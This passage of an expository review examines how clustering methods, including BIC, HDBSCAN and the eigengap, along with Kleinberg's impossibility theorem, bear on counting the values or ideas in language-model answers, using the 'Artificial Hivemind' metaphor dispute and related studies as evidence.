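J\* is the sum of squares for random data spread evenly, and E is the average over many such sets. These sets provide the baseline, the result expected if there were no clusters. The rule picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K+1) minus an allowance for simulation error. Embedded text could be unevenly spread for reasons unrelated to groups, and a large gap might then reflect only that unevenness. Schubert found that the method worked decently on simple data but was unstable on harder sets and failed to recognise evenly scattered points as unclustered.

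*BIC*, the Bayesian information criterion, belongs to *mixture models*. These treat the answers as random draws from several distributions, usually bell-shaped (normal) ones, and each distribution counts as a cluster. A model with more components always fits at least as well, so BIC charges for each extra parameter:

$$\text{BIC}=p\ln n-2\ln L$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is p ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where L is the likelihood (how probable the model makes the data), p is the number of parameters and n is the number of answers. Lower is better. If all components have the same spread, the six points score about 38 with two components and 33 with three. The result depends on the clusters having the shape the model assumes. A long, curved group may need several bell-shaped components to describe it, and BIC will then count it as several clusters.

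Spectral clustering has its own rule for choosing K, the *eigengap*. The researcher links every pair of points with a strength that fades with distance, then collects the strengths in a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. One eigenvalue equals zero for each completely disconnected group, and groups with only weak links between them give eigenvalues close to zero. The researcher therefore sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and sets K to the number that come before the biggest jump. The rule depends on the links fading at the right rate. For the six points, suppose the strength at distance d is exp(−d²/2w²). With w = 1, three eigenvalues are at or near zero and the fourth is about 1.2, which gives three clusters. With w = 4, two are at or near zero and the third is about 1.9, which gives two.

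Schubert recommends the variance ratio, BIC or the gap statistic over the elbow, but doesn't think any of them finds a single correct number of clusters. In his example with 25 artificial groups, going from 7 clusters to 8 brought the largest improvement relative to what he would expect from unclustered data. At 21, every well-separated group had its own cluster, while groups that touched were still joined. At 25, the method recovered all the groups he had generated. He considers 8 useful for the broad structure and 25 for the finest division. For the six points, the same measure improves most at two clusters and for the last time at three.

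### Why sample size and dimension change the count

Larger samples tend to produce more clusters. A theme that appears in one answer in 500 will turn up about twice among 1,000 answers and 20 times among 10,000. With a minimum cluster size of 10, HDBSCAN will treat the theme as noise in the smaller sample but can make it a cluster in the larger one, even though the studied model's values haven't changed.

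BIC has the same tendency, because the evidence for a small difference grows in proportion to the number of answers, n, while the penalty per parameter grows only with ln n. Suppose each answer has five coordinates and all components share one spread. An extra component then adds six parameters, five for its centre and one for its share of the answers. For BIC to favour adding it, the component must raise the average log-likelihood per answer by about 0.14 with 100 answers, but by only about 0.003 with 10,000.

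Real data never follow the assumed distributions exactly. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, points out that a distribution can be almost indistinguishable from a mixture of a few components and still need many more for a close approximation. With enough answers, BIC will start adding components to correct small errors in shape, and it can keep adding them indefinitely as the number of answers grows. A researcher who counts each component as a value would then report more values simply because the study was larger.

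Increasing the dimension, or how many numbers represent each answer, often leads to fewer clusters. With 50 coordinates instead of five, an extra component adds 51 parameters instead of six, so it must improve the fit 8.5 times as much to be selected. If each component can also have its own shape and orientation, an extra one adds 1,326 parameters.

The elbow curve also flattens as the number of dimensions grows. For evenly scattered points in d dimensions, J falls roughly in proportion to 1/K^(2/d), a relationship that Schubert takes from earlier work by Krzanowski and Lai. Doubling K therefore removes three quarters of J in one dimension, half in two, about 13% in ten and little more than 1% in a hundred. Evenly scattered data have no real groups, but a researcher who stops when another cluster removes less than 5% of J would get about 39 clusters in one dimension and one cluster in a hundred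 dimensions. Reducing the dimensions before clustering can therefore change the count even when the answers stay the same.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better clustering method may not settle how many clusters there are. Kleinberg (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* that no method can meet three conditions that each seem like common sense. A method here is any procedure that takes the distances between points and returns one division into clusters.

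- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres should make no difference.
- *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same cluster move closer together, or stay put, and points in different clusters move further apart, or stay put, the clusters don't change.

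The first two conditions, scale invariance and richness, conflict even when there are only two points (*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*, 2017). Rescaling can turn the distance between two points into any other distance, so a scale-invariant method must either always join them or always separate them. But richness requires both groupings to be possible.

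With more points, the conflict comes from clusters inside clusters. Suppose a method returns the three pairs for 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. Consistency then requires it to return the same pairs whenever distances within pairs are at most 1 and distances between pairs are at least 21, because any such arrangement only tightens the pairs and spreads them out. By richness, other distances must lead the method to join the first two pairs. Suppose consistency then guarantees this two-cluster answer whenever distances within the two clusters are at most 3 and distances between them are at least 30. (The exact limits don't matter.)

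If the points are at 0, 0.01, 2, 2.01, 40 and 40.01, the first four are at most 2.01 apart and the last two are more than 37 away from them, so the method must return two clusters. Multiplying every position by 20 makes the distances within pairs 0.2 and those between pairs at least 39.8, so the method must return three. But under scale invariance, multiplying by 20 can't change the answer.

Kleinberg's proof works the same way and establishes a stronger result. If a method is scale invariant and consistent, no division it can return is a subdivision of another. For example, if such a method returns "honesty" as one cluster for one set of distances, it can't split that cluster into "admitting errors" and "not deceiving" for another set while leaving the other clusters unchanged.

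Any two of the conditions can hold together. Kleinberg shows this with *single linkage*, which joins points, closest first, until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed K violates richness, because only divisions into K clusters are possible. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance. For example, with a limit of 2, multiplying the six positions by ten leaves every point in its own cluster. Stopping at a fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. With a fraction of one tenth, the limit for the six points is 2.1, which gives three clusters. If the last pair moves out to 50 and 51, the limit rises to 5.1 and the first two pairs merge, even though the only change was to move the last pair further from the others.

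K-means fails consistency as well as richness. Kleinberg's example has a large, loose cluster and a small, tight one. If the large cluster contracts into two dense halves, the best two centres can be one in each half, with none in the small cluster.

### Replies to the theorem

Most replies to Kleinberg's impossibility theorem dispute its consistency condition. Moving a cluster's members closer together can create new groups inside it, and a sensible method should be free to report them. Kleinberg himself considered weakening the condition. If a method may subdivide the old clusters after such a change, the impossibility still holds, but only narrowly, because some methods can then return every division except the one that puts each point in its own cluster. If a method may either subdivide or merge the old clusters, all the conditions can hold together.

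In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David apply the conditions to scores for proposed divisions of the data, instead of to methods that must choose one division. Consistency then means that tightening a division's clusters and moving them apart must not worsen its score. Another division's score may improve more, so the best division can change. In their example, the data divide well into six clusters, but after the clusters are tightened and moved apart in this way, a division into three describes the data better. Scale invariance, richness and this weaker form of consistency are compatible, and Ackerman and Ben-David give several scores that satisfy all three.

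This removes the contradiction but doesn't produce a single correct count, because their own scores give different best counts for the six points. Two of the scores use one representative point from each cluster. *Relative margin* divides each point's distance to its nearest representative by its distance to the next nearest, then averages the result over the points that aren't representatives. Lower is better, and the best choice of representatives gives 0.12 for two clusters and 0.19 for three. *Additive margin* subtracts the distances instead, then divides the average difference by the average distance within clusters. Higher is better, and the results are about 5.5 for two clusters and 7.3 for three. Two clusters are therefore better by relative margin and three by additive margin, so a researcher who accepts all the conditions still has to choose between scores.

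*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) instead considers methods that return a tree of clusters within clusters. The tree for the six points can contain both the three pairs and the group of four, so nobody has to choose between them. Such a method can satisfy all of Kleinberg's conditions at once when they are adapted to trees. However, infinitely many methods do so, and none finds everything the others find. Kuroda and colleagues also prove that any finite number of these methods agree on clusters that are sufficiently well separated, so the lack of a unique answer doesn't make every grouping equally good.

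### Real kinds or useful tools

Some researchers cluster data to discover groups that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, as a biologist might when looking for species. Others want a convenient division, as a company does when it splits its customers into segments. Hennig calls these *realist* and *constructive* aims. The aim determines how to judge the number of clusters, because a biologist can be wrong about how many species exist, whereas a company's number of segments can only be more or less useful to it.

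The case for realism is that some groupings don't fit the data. Nearly every reasonable rule separates the pair at 20 and 21 from the rest. Hennig accepts that reality limits what researchers can sensibly say, but he denies that data alone can reveal the true clusters. Someone still has to decide what kind of difference counts. Researchers can define social class by ownership, occupation, education or patterns of contact, and each definition may pick out a real division of the same people. A real division may also produce no clusters in the data. For example, men and women might give much the same answers to an attitude survey.

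Even when we know exactly how the data were generated, the number of clusters depends on how we define a cluster. Hennig constructs a distribution from five bell-shaped components. Two components share a centre, so the distribution has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have no deep valley between them, so a suitable density threshold leaves three dense regions. The correct count is therefore five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster is defined as a component, a peak or a dense region. K-means, when set to find five clusters, divides the same distribution in yet another way. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) explains that k-means heavily penalises large distances within clusters, while real groups can be widely spread.

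Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing why the user wants clusters and how they will be used. They propose a catalogue of clustering problems, each with its own tests, in place of the search for a best general method. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, considers the choice of method the field's most important challenge, because different algorithms often give drastically different results.

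A critic could object that letting purpose decide the clusters makes the result subjective, since a researcher could pick whichever grouping supports a favourite conclusion. Hennig's answer is that researchers should explain what they want their clusters to be like and choose variables because they matter to the question. If they revise their aims after seeing the results, they should normally confirm the new clusters on fresh data. Being open about the choice doesn't prevent a bad one, but it lets readers see and dispute it.

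### What this means for counting values

Values are closer to Hennig's social classes than to well-separated species, partly because narrow values nest inside broader ones. Suppose the points at 0 and 1 are two requests to admit errors, those at 4 and 5 are two requests not to deceive people, and those at 20 and 21 are two requests to leave abusive chats. With three clusters, the researcher reports admitting errors, not deceiving and protection from abuse. With two, the first four answers are grouped as "honesty". An engineer who wants to reduce unreported errors needs the three clusters, while "honesty" may be specific enough for a broad comparison of two models.

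Values also overlap, and a tree can't always represent that. Among the eight invented answers, "Do not use me to deceive" is both an appeal to honesty and an objection to a bad use. Each of those categories also includes an answer that the other lacks, so neither is nested in the other. In the trees that Kuroda and colleagues study, two clusters must be either separate or nested, so no such tree can include both categories. Giving an answer several value labels solves this, but the researcher still has to decide how finely to divide the labels.

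A model might have a definite number of distinct dispositions behind its answers, as a realist about model values could argue, but Hennig's five-component example suggests that this number need not match the number of clusters. Two dispositions could produce similar answers, much as two of his components share a centre, and a single disposition could produce very different answers to different questions. The number of clusters is therefore poor evidence for the number of dispositions.

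The question of how many values a model expresses may have no answer until someone states the purpose and the resolution. The published lists described earlier range from 3 values to 3,302, but they come from different texts and serve different uses, so the longer list doesn't make the shorter one wrong. Even with identical texts, one study could report five values for one model and another study twelve for a second model solely because the second study used a finer resolution setting or a larger sample.

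## How far do the clusters move when the method changes?

Researchers can get different numbers of clusters from the same answers. If every reasonable method gave between five and seven clusters, a reader could treat a published "six" as roughly right. Some of the most detailed evidence on how much the number varies comes from a dispute about metaphors rather than values, in which critics clustered the same answers in many ways and published the counts.

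### Two clusters of metaphors about time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat themselves when they answer open questions, and that different models give strikingly similar answers. For their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted the 1,250 answers into embeddings and used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to two coordinates. The plot had a large group of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In the version that critics quote, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters".

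The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) reports that the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The Decoder reported that only two dominant clusters emerged, which makes it sound as if the 25 models produced only two ideas.

A two-dimensional plot can hide some of the groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a plot leaves out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 2,150 answers to the time prompt that Jiang and colleagues had given them from the original project. The first two components kept 18% to 19% of the variance (the total spread) in these answers. Keeping 90% took 152 components with one embedding model and 186 with another.

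### New answers and three clustering methods

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 models, asking each for metaphors about 12 topics chosen in advance, including time, love, food and the Internet. Each model gave 50 answers per topic, making 750 answers per topic and 9,000 in all. When the researchers repeated the original two-coordinate plot, the answers formed more than two groups for every topic, and about six for the topic of time.

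They then ran three clustering methods on longer embeddings of 128 numbers per answer. A mixture model, using BIC to set the number of components, gave 22 to 41 clusters per topic. HDBSCAN gave 6 to 17, and the eigengap method gave 4 to 23. On the topic of time, the three methods gave 31, 11 and 14 clusters, respectively.

None of the methods gave two clusters for any topic, and Schaeffer and colleagues base their argument on this agreement, not on any exact count. But one method gave almost three times as many clusters as another.

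Smaller changes also affected the cluster counts. Using 256 numbers per answer instead of 128 widened the mixture model's range to between 20 and 52 clusters. To check the time prompt, the researchers changed "about time" to "involving time", the wording Jiang and colleagues had used. Across the 13 models still available, HDBSCAN gave ten clusters with either wording, while the eigengap count fell from 13 to 8. For one set of answers, BIC scores were nearly tied for 32, 66 and 67 clusters. Reporting only the best score would have hidden the fact that twice as many clusters fitted about as well.

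### Two settings of one method

HDBSCAN has two main settings, the minimum cluster size and the number of nearest neighbours it uses to judge density. Schaeffer and colleagues tried every minimum size from 3 to 100 with every number of neighbours from 1 to 10, which took 11,760 runs across the 12 topics. The table gives the median number of clusters per topic for some of the settings.

| Minimum cluster size | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours |
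|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 | 19 | 10 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The median falls from 32.5 to 3.5 even though the answers and embeddings stay the same. With a minimum cluster size of 5, a theme can form a cluster if it appears in fewer than 1% of the 750 answers, but with a minimum of 50 it must appear in nearly 7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a minimum cluster size of 15 and one neighbour for their main results. They acknowledge that one neighbour gives the most clusters for any given minimum size. At a minimum size of 15 the difference is modest, with 11.5 clusters for one neighbour and 8 for the setting at the other extreme.

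They report two or fewer clusters in 11% of the runs, mostly where the minimum cluster size was above about 5% of the answers. They also write that only two topics ever had so few clusters, one of them only at the most extreme setting. A single topic accounts for about 8% of the runs, so the 11% figure and the claim about two topics don't quite fit together. Two clusters is an unusual result for these answers, but a researcher who wanted it could choose settings that produce it.

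### The original project's answers

Most of the 15 models were newer than those in the original study, so the higher counts might have come from the models rather than the methods. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the same methods on 2,150 answers from the original project. These came from 43 models with published parameters, not the 25 models behind the original plot. They also drew three smaller samples, each with 750 answers from 15 of the 43 models, to match the size of their own collection.

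| Method | Newer models, 750 answers | Original project, 2,150 answers | Original project, 750 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 15 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Eigengap | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The mixture model found fewer than half as many clusters in samples of 750 answers as it did in 2,150. The smaller samples also included fewer AI models, which might explain part of the drop. HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size of 15 answers was a stricter requirement in the smaller samples, because 15 is 2% of 750 but only 0.7% of 2,150.

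The last column gives the original claim more support than Schaeffer and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that clustering methods found more than two clusters in the original answers "at essentially every setting", apart from deliberately coarse ones. But in the samples of 750, HDBSCAN and the eigengap gave one to three clusters at the standard settings. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these methods merge neighbouring clusters when the answers lie close together, so a count of two doesn't mean the models had only two ideas. This is plausible, and the mixture model always found far more than two clusters. However, they also warn that mixture models can split data too finely in high dimensions, so its higher counts are inconclusive too.

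Three other settings returned two clusters on all 2,150 answers: HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 50, the eigengap with each answer linked to its 50 nearest neighbours instead of 20, and HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 10 on embeddings from OpenAI's model instead of Google's.

Schaeffer and colleagues call all three settings coarse, but a minimum cluster size of 10 is finer than the 15 they used elsewhere. A lower minimum normally gives more clusters, so the change of embedding model probably explains why the count fell from five to two. Jiang and colleagues also used OpenAI's model for their plot. A critic and a defender of the original claim could each run HDBSCAN on these answers with a well-known embedding model and a sensible minimum size, and get the count they expected.

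With a minimum cluster size of 50, HDBSCAN classed every answer in the samples of 750 as noise and so found no clusters. The same setting gives two clusters or none, depending on how many answers the researcher collected.

### What the answers compare time to

Finding two clusters wouldn't show that they are about rivers and weavers, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a label model, Claude Fable 5, read the answers and record what each one compared time to, without using embeddings. The model worked through the answers in batches and added a new comparison to its list whenever none of the existing ones fitted. The researchers' procedure merged duplicates, such as "conveyor belt" and "train", only after the model had finished.

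Of the 750 new answers, 604 (80.5%) compared time to a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with 33 rarer comparisons. Some answers contained several metaphors and count more than once. In the original project's answers, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, so the second cluster in the original description was not the second most common comparison.

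Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such uneven shares with the *effective number*, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is the share of category i. Four equally common categories have an effective number of 4, and the number falls as the shares become less equal. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 0.64, which gives an effective number of about 1.9, while two equally common categories give exactly 2. A reader could hardly tell these two cases apart from the effective number alone, so a study that reports it should also give the largest share.

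For the new answers about time, the effective number depends heavily on how one treats answers with several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues report the first and last rows below, and the middle row follows from their counts.

| What counts | Answers with "river" | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Every metaphor in every answer | 80.5% | 6.23 |
| Only the first metaphor in each answer | 76% | 2.6 |
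| Only answers with a single metaphor | 85.1% | 1.86 |

The share of rivers barely changes, but the effective number changes more than threefold because 132 answers offered a menu of metaphors for the user to choose from. These answers came from only five of the 15 models. Three Gemini models offered menus more than 80% of the time, and the five OpenAI models never did. Of the 37 comparisons on the final list, 26 appeared only in these menus.

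In the original project's answers, one model had almost the same effect. QwQ-32B-Preview answered with brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers contained more than a third of all the comparisons the label model recorded. Without this model, the effective number for the remaining 2,100 answers fell from 7.11 to 2.05.

A study of values could make the same mistake. If one model answered "What would you change about how you are used?" with a list of ten possibilities, a multi-label count would make the whole group look more varied. The extra variety would come from that model's habit of writing lists, and wouldn't show that any model cares about all ten.

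The labels also explain how an algorithm can find many clusters when most answers use the same comparison. The label model recorded the point each answer's metaphor made about time, for example that no moment can be kept. It found 49 such points in the river answers alone. A mixture model might separate the river answers by these points, or by wording and length, and return dozens of clusters of answers that all compare time to a river. The count of 31 clusters is therefore weak evidence that the models had 31 ideas, and the shares are much better evidence about what they wrote.

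The shares also depend on how finely the labels divide the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a coarser reading would merge "ocean" and "tide" into "river", while a finer one would split "river". Either would change the effective number. They claim only that, at every level of detail they examined, no second comparison came close to the first.

### Measures of variety can disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked whether time was a typical topic. Time was the most repetitive of the 12 topics when they measured the average similarity between answers from the same model, but the second most varied when they used *effective rank*, which applies the formula for the effective number to the shares of variance in each direction. The answers about time lie close together, but the small differences between them point in many directions. A researcher could therefore truthfully call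 the topic unusually repetitive or unusually varied, depending on the measure.

The same problem arose when the researchers reworded the prompts. One version told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, and the effective rank for all models together, averaged over the 12 topics, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The researchers then had the label model sort samples of the answers by their main idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

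The poet prompt might have changed the phrasing far more than the ideas. The label model may also have missed some new ideas, because it could not match around 40% of the reworded answers to any idea common enough to keep, compared with 20% of the ordinary answers.

### What remains of the original claim

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to the criticism, but what appears to be a later version of their paper changes the wording. It describes the answers as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". This describes the plot and could be true even if the full embeddings contain many clusters. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted the change.

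The plot was one illustration of a broader claim about repetition, which some of the new results support. A river appears in four fifths of the new answers and nine tenths of the original ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model to the same prompt, which agrees with the original finding that it is typically above 0.8. They don't deny that the answers concentrate on one metaphor, but they dispute how much the similarity proves, because any two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other to some extent.

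The remaining disagreement is about the shape of the distribution, which could affect what developers should do. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a better prompt might bring out more of the rarer metaphors if a model already produces them now and then, but that otherwise only a change to the model itself could help. The rarer metaphors in their collection came mostly from the few models that wrote menus, and they did not test whether each model has its own range of alternatives. Their results therefore rule out two main clusters, at least by content, but do not show how much variety a typical model has.

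### Random seeds and limits on the count

A *random seed* is the number that fixes a method's random choices, such as the starting centres in k-means. Running a method with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) did this with exam questions in *JE-IRT*. They built embeddings that reflect both what a question says and which language models answer it correctly. They then used k-means to sort questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into 57 clusters.

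Yao and colleagues compared the clusters with the subjects using *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 when the clusters carry no information about the subjects and 1 when the two match exactly. The score was 0.380 with one text-embedding model and 0.409 with another. They report that their findings were stable across random seeds and cluster counts, including the finding that questions from one subject tended to be spread over several clusters.

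This is encouraging, but two runs can have the same overall score and still put many questions in different clusters. A list of values depends on which answers are grouped together, so it could change even if the scores stayed the same. Also, the study used exam questions, whose subjects are probably easier to tell apart than people's or models' reasons.

For each topic in the metaphor study, the label model sorted two random samples of 100 short free-text answers each by main idea. For 11 of the 12 topics, the share of the most common idea differed between the samples by at most 9 percentage points. For the Internet, the share was 73% in one sample and 52% in the other. That 21-point gap is larger than random sampling would usually produce with samples of this size. The label model may have defined the main idea more narrowly the second time.

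Researchers sometimes limit the number of clusters before they run the method. In the following two cases, the procedure could not have returned two clusters, whatever the data looked like. In a separate analysis of 50 varied prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues rejected HDBSCAN's result if it had fewer than three clusters, more than ten, or more than half the answers classed as noise. This happened for 34 of the prompts, and for those they used spectral clustering with five clusters. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, clustered a model's internal states and chose the number of larger groups by the eigengap, but required at least four.

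These limits may be reasonable, because Schaeffer and colleagues only wanted to know how similar answers from different clusters are. Using three or eight clusters instead of five moved the median similarity only from 0.715 to 0.728. Readers would be misled only if they took the number of clusters as a finding.

### A conclusion that did not depend on the count

Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, gives another example of a result that held when the number of clusters changed. To group 363 American metropolitan areas by economic similarity, he had Claude Opus 4.8 write a 500-word description of each area's economy, embedded the descriptions in five different ways, and used k-means to make five clusters each time.

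The clusters changed considerably with the embedding method. The largest contained 25% of the areas with one method and 42% with another, and the smallest ranged from 16 areas to 57. Every method still produced recognisable types, such as areas that depend on energy, areas built around universities and government, and areas that have lost industry.

Freyaldenhoven then compared the clusters with employment records, which the clustering had not used. He reports that clusters based on the descriptions separated local employment patterns more sharply than clusters based on selected industry and population statistics. His broad finding, that the groups differ in their economic descriptions and employment patterns, held when he changed the number of clusters.

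He also gave all 363 descriptions to a language model and asked it to form the groups directly. The model left out some areas and added others that were not on the list. Anyone who uses a label model to group many answers in one step should therefore at least check that every answer appears exactly once.

Freyaldenhoven chose five clusters as a compromise between making them easy to interpret and allowing for enough variation, and he doesn't claim that they are five real types of city. Depending on the embedding method, 77% to 90% of the variation in the embeddings remained inside the clusters, so areas in the same cluster still differed a great deal. His conclusion depends only on areas in the same cluster having more in common than areas in different ones, which can be true with four clusters or with eight. A study of whether one model appeals to honesty more often than another could likewise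 repeat the comparison with finer and coarser categories.

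## Do answers in one cluster share an intent, or only topic and wording?

Answers that every method groups together might still share only their wording. In the invented example, A and B both ask to remember past chats, but for different reasons, and C and G both begin "Nothing, I", though only C claims to be content. The answers in each pair are 1 apart in the invented positions, while A and F, which share the aim of serving users better, are 7.2 apart. Those positions are based on the assumption that shared wording brings answers closer together, and studies of real embeddings suggest that it often does.

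### What brings two embeddings together

Texts with similar meanings usually share other features, and embedding models learn those too. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the example of a political scientist who runs k-means on a mix of senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills. Some clusters then contain mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, because the two differ so much in style. In embeddings of Swiss court summaries written in German and French, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost exactly.

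The usual rules for choosing K, the number of clusters, don't ensure that answers in one cluster share an intent. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian and chose K by silhouette score. The clusters matched the languages so closely that they could stand in for language labels. A researcher looking for legal topics would have seen a good score and could have started naming the clusters as topics. A study that questions AI models in several languages also risks grouping answers by language.

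A model's style seems to matter less, at least across topics. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to unrelated prompts and found a median similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. Style and length could still matter among answers to a single question, since those answers share a topic. The answers described earlier that offered several metaphors came from only five models, so a cluster of long answers with several options would mostly contain those models' answers.

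Embeddings also handle negation badly, as the Claude Shannon example showed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a system that groups students for classroom debates, reports trying and then dropping embeddings from the OpenAI model that Jiang and colleagues used, because "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" were highly similar.

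Retraining can help models handle negation better. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports improvements from fine-tuning on contrasting examples written by a language model, but performance on some other benchmarks fell when the researchers applied the method to embeddings from large language models. Without this kind of retraining, "I want to be remembered" and "I don't want to be remembered" could easily share a cluster called "memory".

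### How similar are answers that express different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. One such pair is a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost anything would exceed this baseline. Two people's answers to the same question would also score far above 0.11, just because they share a topic.

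Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers from the original project that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. They identified different ideas in two ways. In one, they clustered the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts and paired answers from different clusters. In the other, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one core idea.

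| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to the label model | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

So a pair can score above 0.8 even when one answer uses a river metaphor and the other a thief metaphor. The original finding still partly holds, because ordinary pairs pass 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs that the label model classed as having different ideas. These ratios may be slightly too low, because the figures in the last row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary method gave figures at least as high.

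The new baseline also has weaknesses. The third row is partly circular because its clusters come from the same embeddings used to measure similarity, so the label model's figures deserve more weight. The baseline tends to rise as the ideas become narrower, because when one idea is split in two, some pairs of very similar answers then count as having different ideas.

The largest gap is the lack of human answers. If all models share a way of writing, the baseline includes it too, so comparing answers with the baseline understates how much the models converge. People might also concentrate on a few ideas. For example, the comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants on three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

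In their results, similarity partly predicts whether two answers share an idea. When a pair of answers that share an idea is compared with a pair that don't, the first pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. No single cut-off would suit every question, because the typical similarity of different-idea pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 prompts. A cut-off that separates ideas on one question would merge them on another.

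### Justifications that recur across models

A researcher can cluster the reasons in answers instead of the whole answers. Wright, Arora and colleagues did this in *LLM Tropes* (2024) with six models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. They gave each model the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, each in 420 versions that varied the instruction and asked the model to answer as, for example, a far-left person or an 81-year-old. They split the free-text answers, about 70,000 in all, into sentences, embedded the sentences and clustered them with DBSCAN. A label model then removed clusters that contained no reason, such as repetitions of "I agree with the proposition".

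This left 584 recurring justifications, which Wright and colleagues call tropes, and most came from at least two models. Among the statements about social values, 32 tropes appeared under every political persona, even though answers to the multiple-choice version differed greatly between personas. They conclude that similar justifications recur across models and prompts even when the stances differ.

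The researchers separated supporting from opposing answers before clustering, so the two sides of one statement could never share a trope. A trope common to far-left and far-right personas therefore comes from answers that took the same side, and doesn't show one reason leading to opposite conclusions. The researchers assumed that the same reason would rarely appear on both sides, but one of their examples, that theatres and museums provide valuable cultural experiences, could either support public funding or be a concession in an answer that opposes it. Separating the sides first was probably still wise, because embeddings handle negation poorly.

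The clusters also capture repeated phrasing as much as repeated reasoning. DBSCAN linked only sentences with a similarity of at least 0.85, and the filtering discarded 95% of the 570,000 sentences. Many of the remaining sentences are near copies, such as those from several models about a "more equitable society" with opportunities for everyone "regardless of their background". The method could therefore miss a reason that each model words differently. Even within these tight clusters, a model trained to detect entailment classified only 47.1% of sentences as implying the short version of their trope, and 52.3% as merely compatible with it.

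Later work gives more reasons for caution about grouping answers by justification. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) reports that leading methods for comparing arguments still often confuse a shared argument with other linguistic similarities. *LLM Tropes* also can't show how often people given the same 62 statements would repeat each other's reasons, a question raised by the baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues.

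### Using entailment instead of embeddings

Grouping answers by mutual entailment avoids some of these problems. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) compared it with grouping by embeddings on factual questions. They took nine answers from a model to each question, grouped them by meaning and turned the groups into a multiple-choice question. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it then gave to its original answer. The scores below measure how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, and the ranges cover seven models.

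| How the answers were grouped | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Embeddings, best cut-off for each model | 0.924–0.936 | 0.800–0.841 |
| Embeddings, k-means with K from 2 to 4 | 0.863–0.913 | 0.720–0.792 |
| No grouping | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |

Entailment and the best embedding cut-off are nearly tied on TriviaQA, but entailment is ahead for every model on Natural Questions, by 0.012 to 0.021. This comparison favors the embeddings, because their best cut-off was chosen after the results were known. K-means did about as well as no grouping, perhaps because it has to return two or more clusters even when all nine answers agree.

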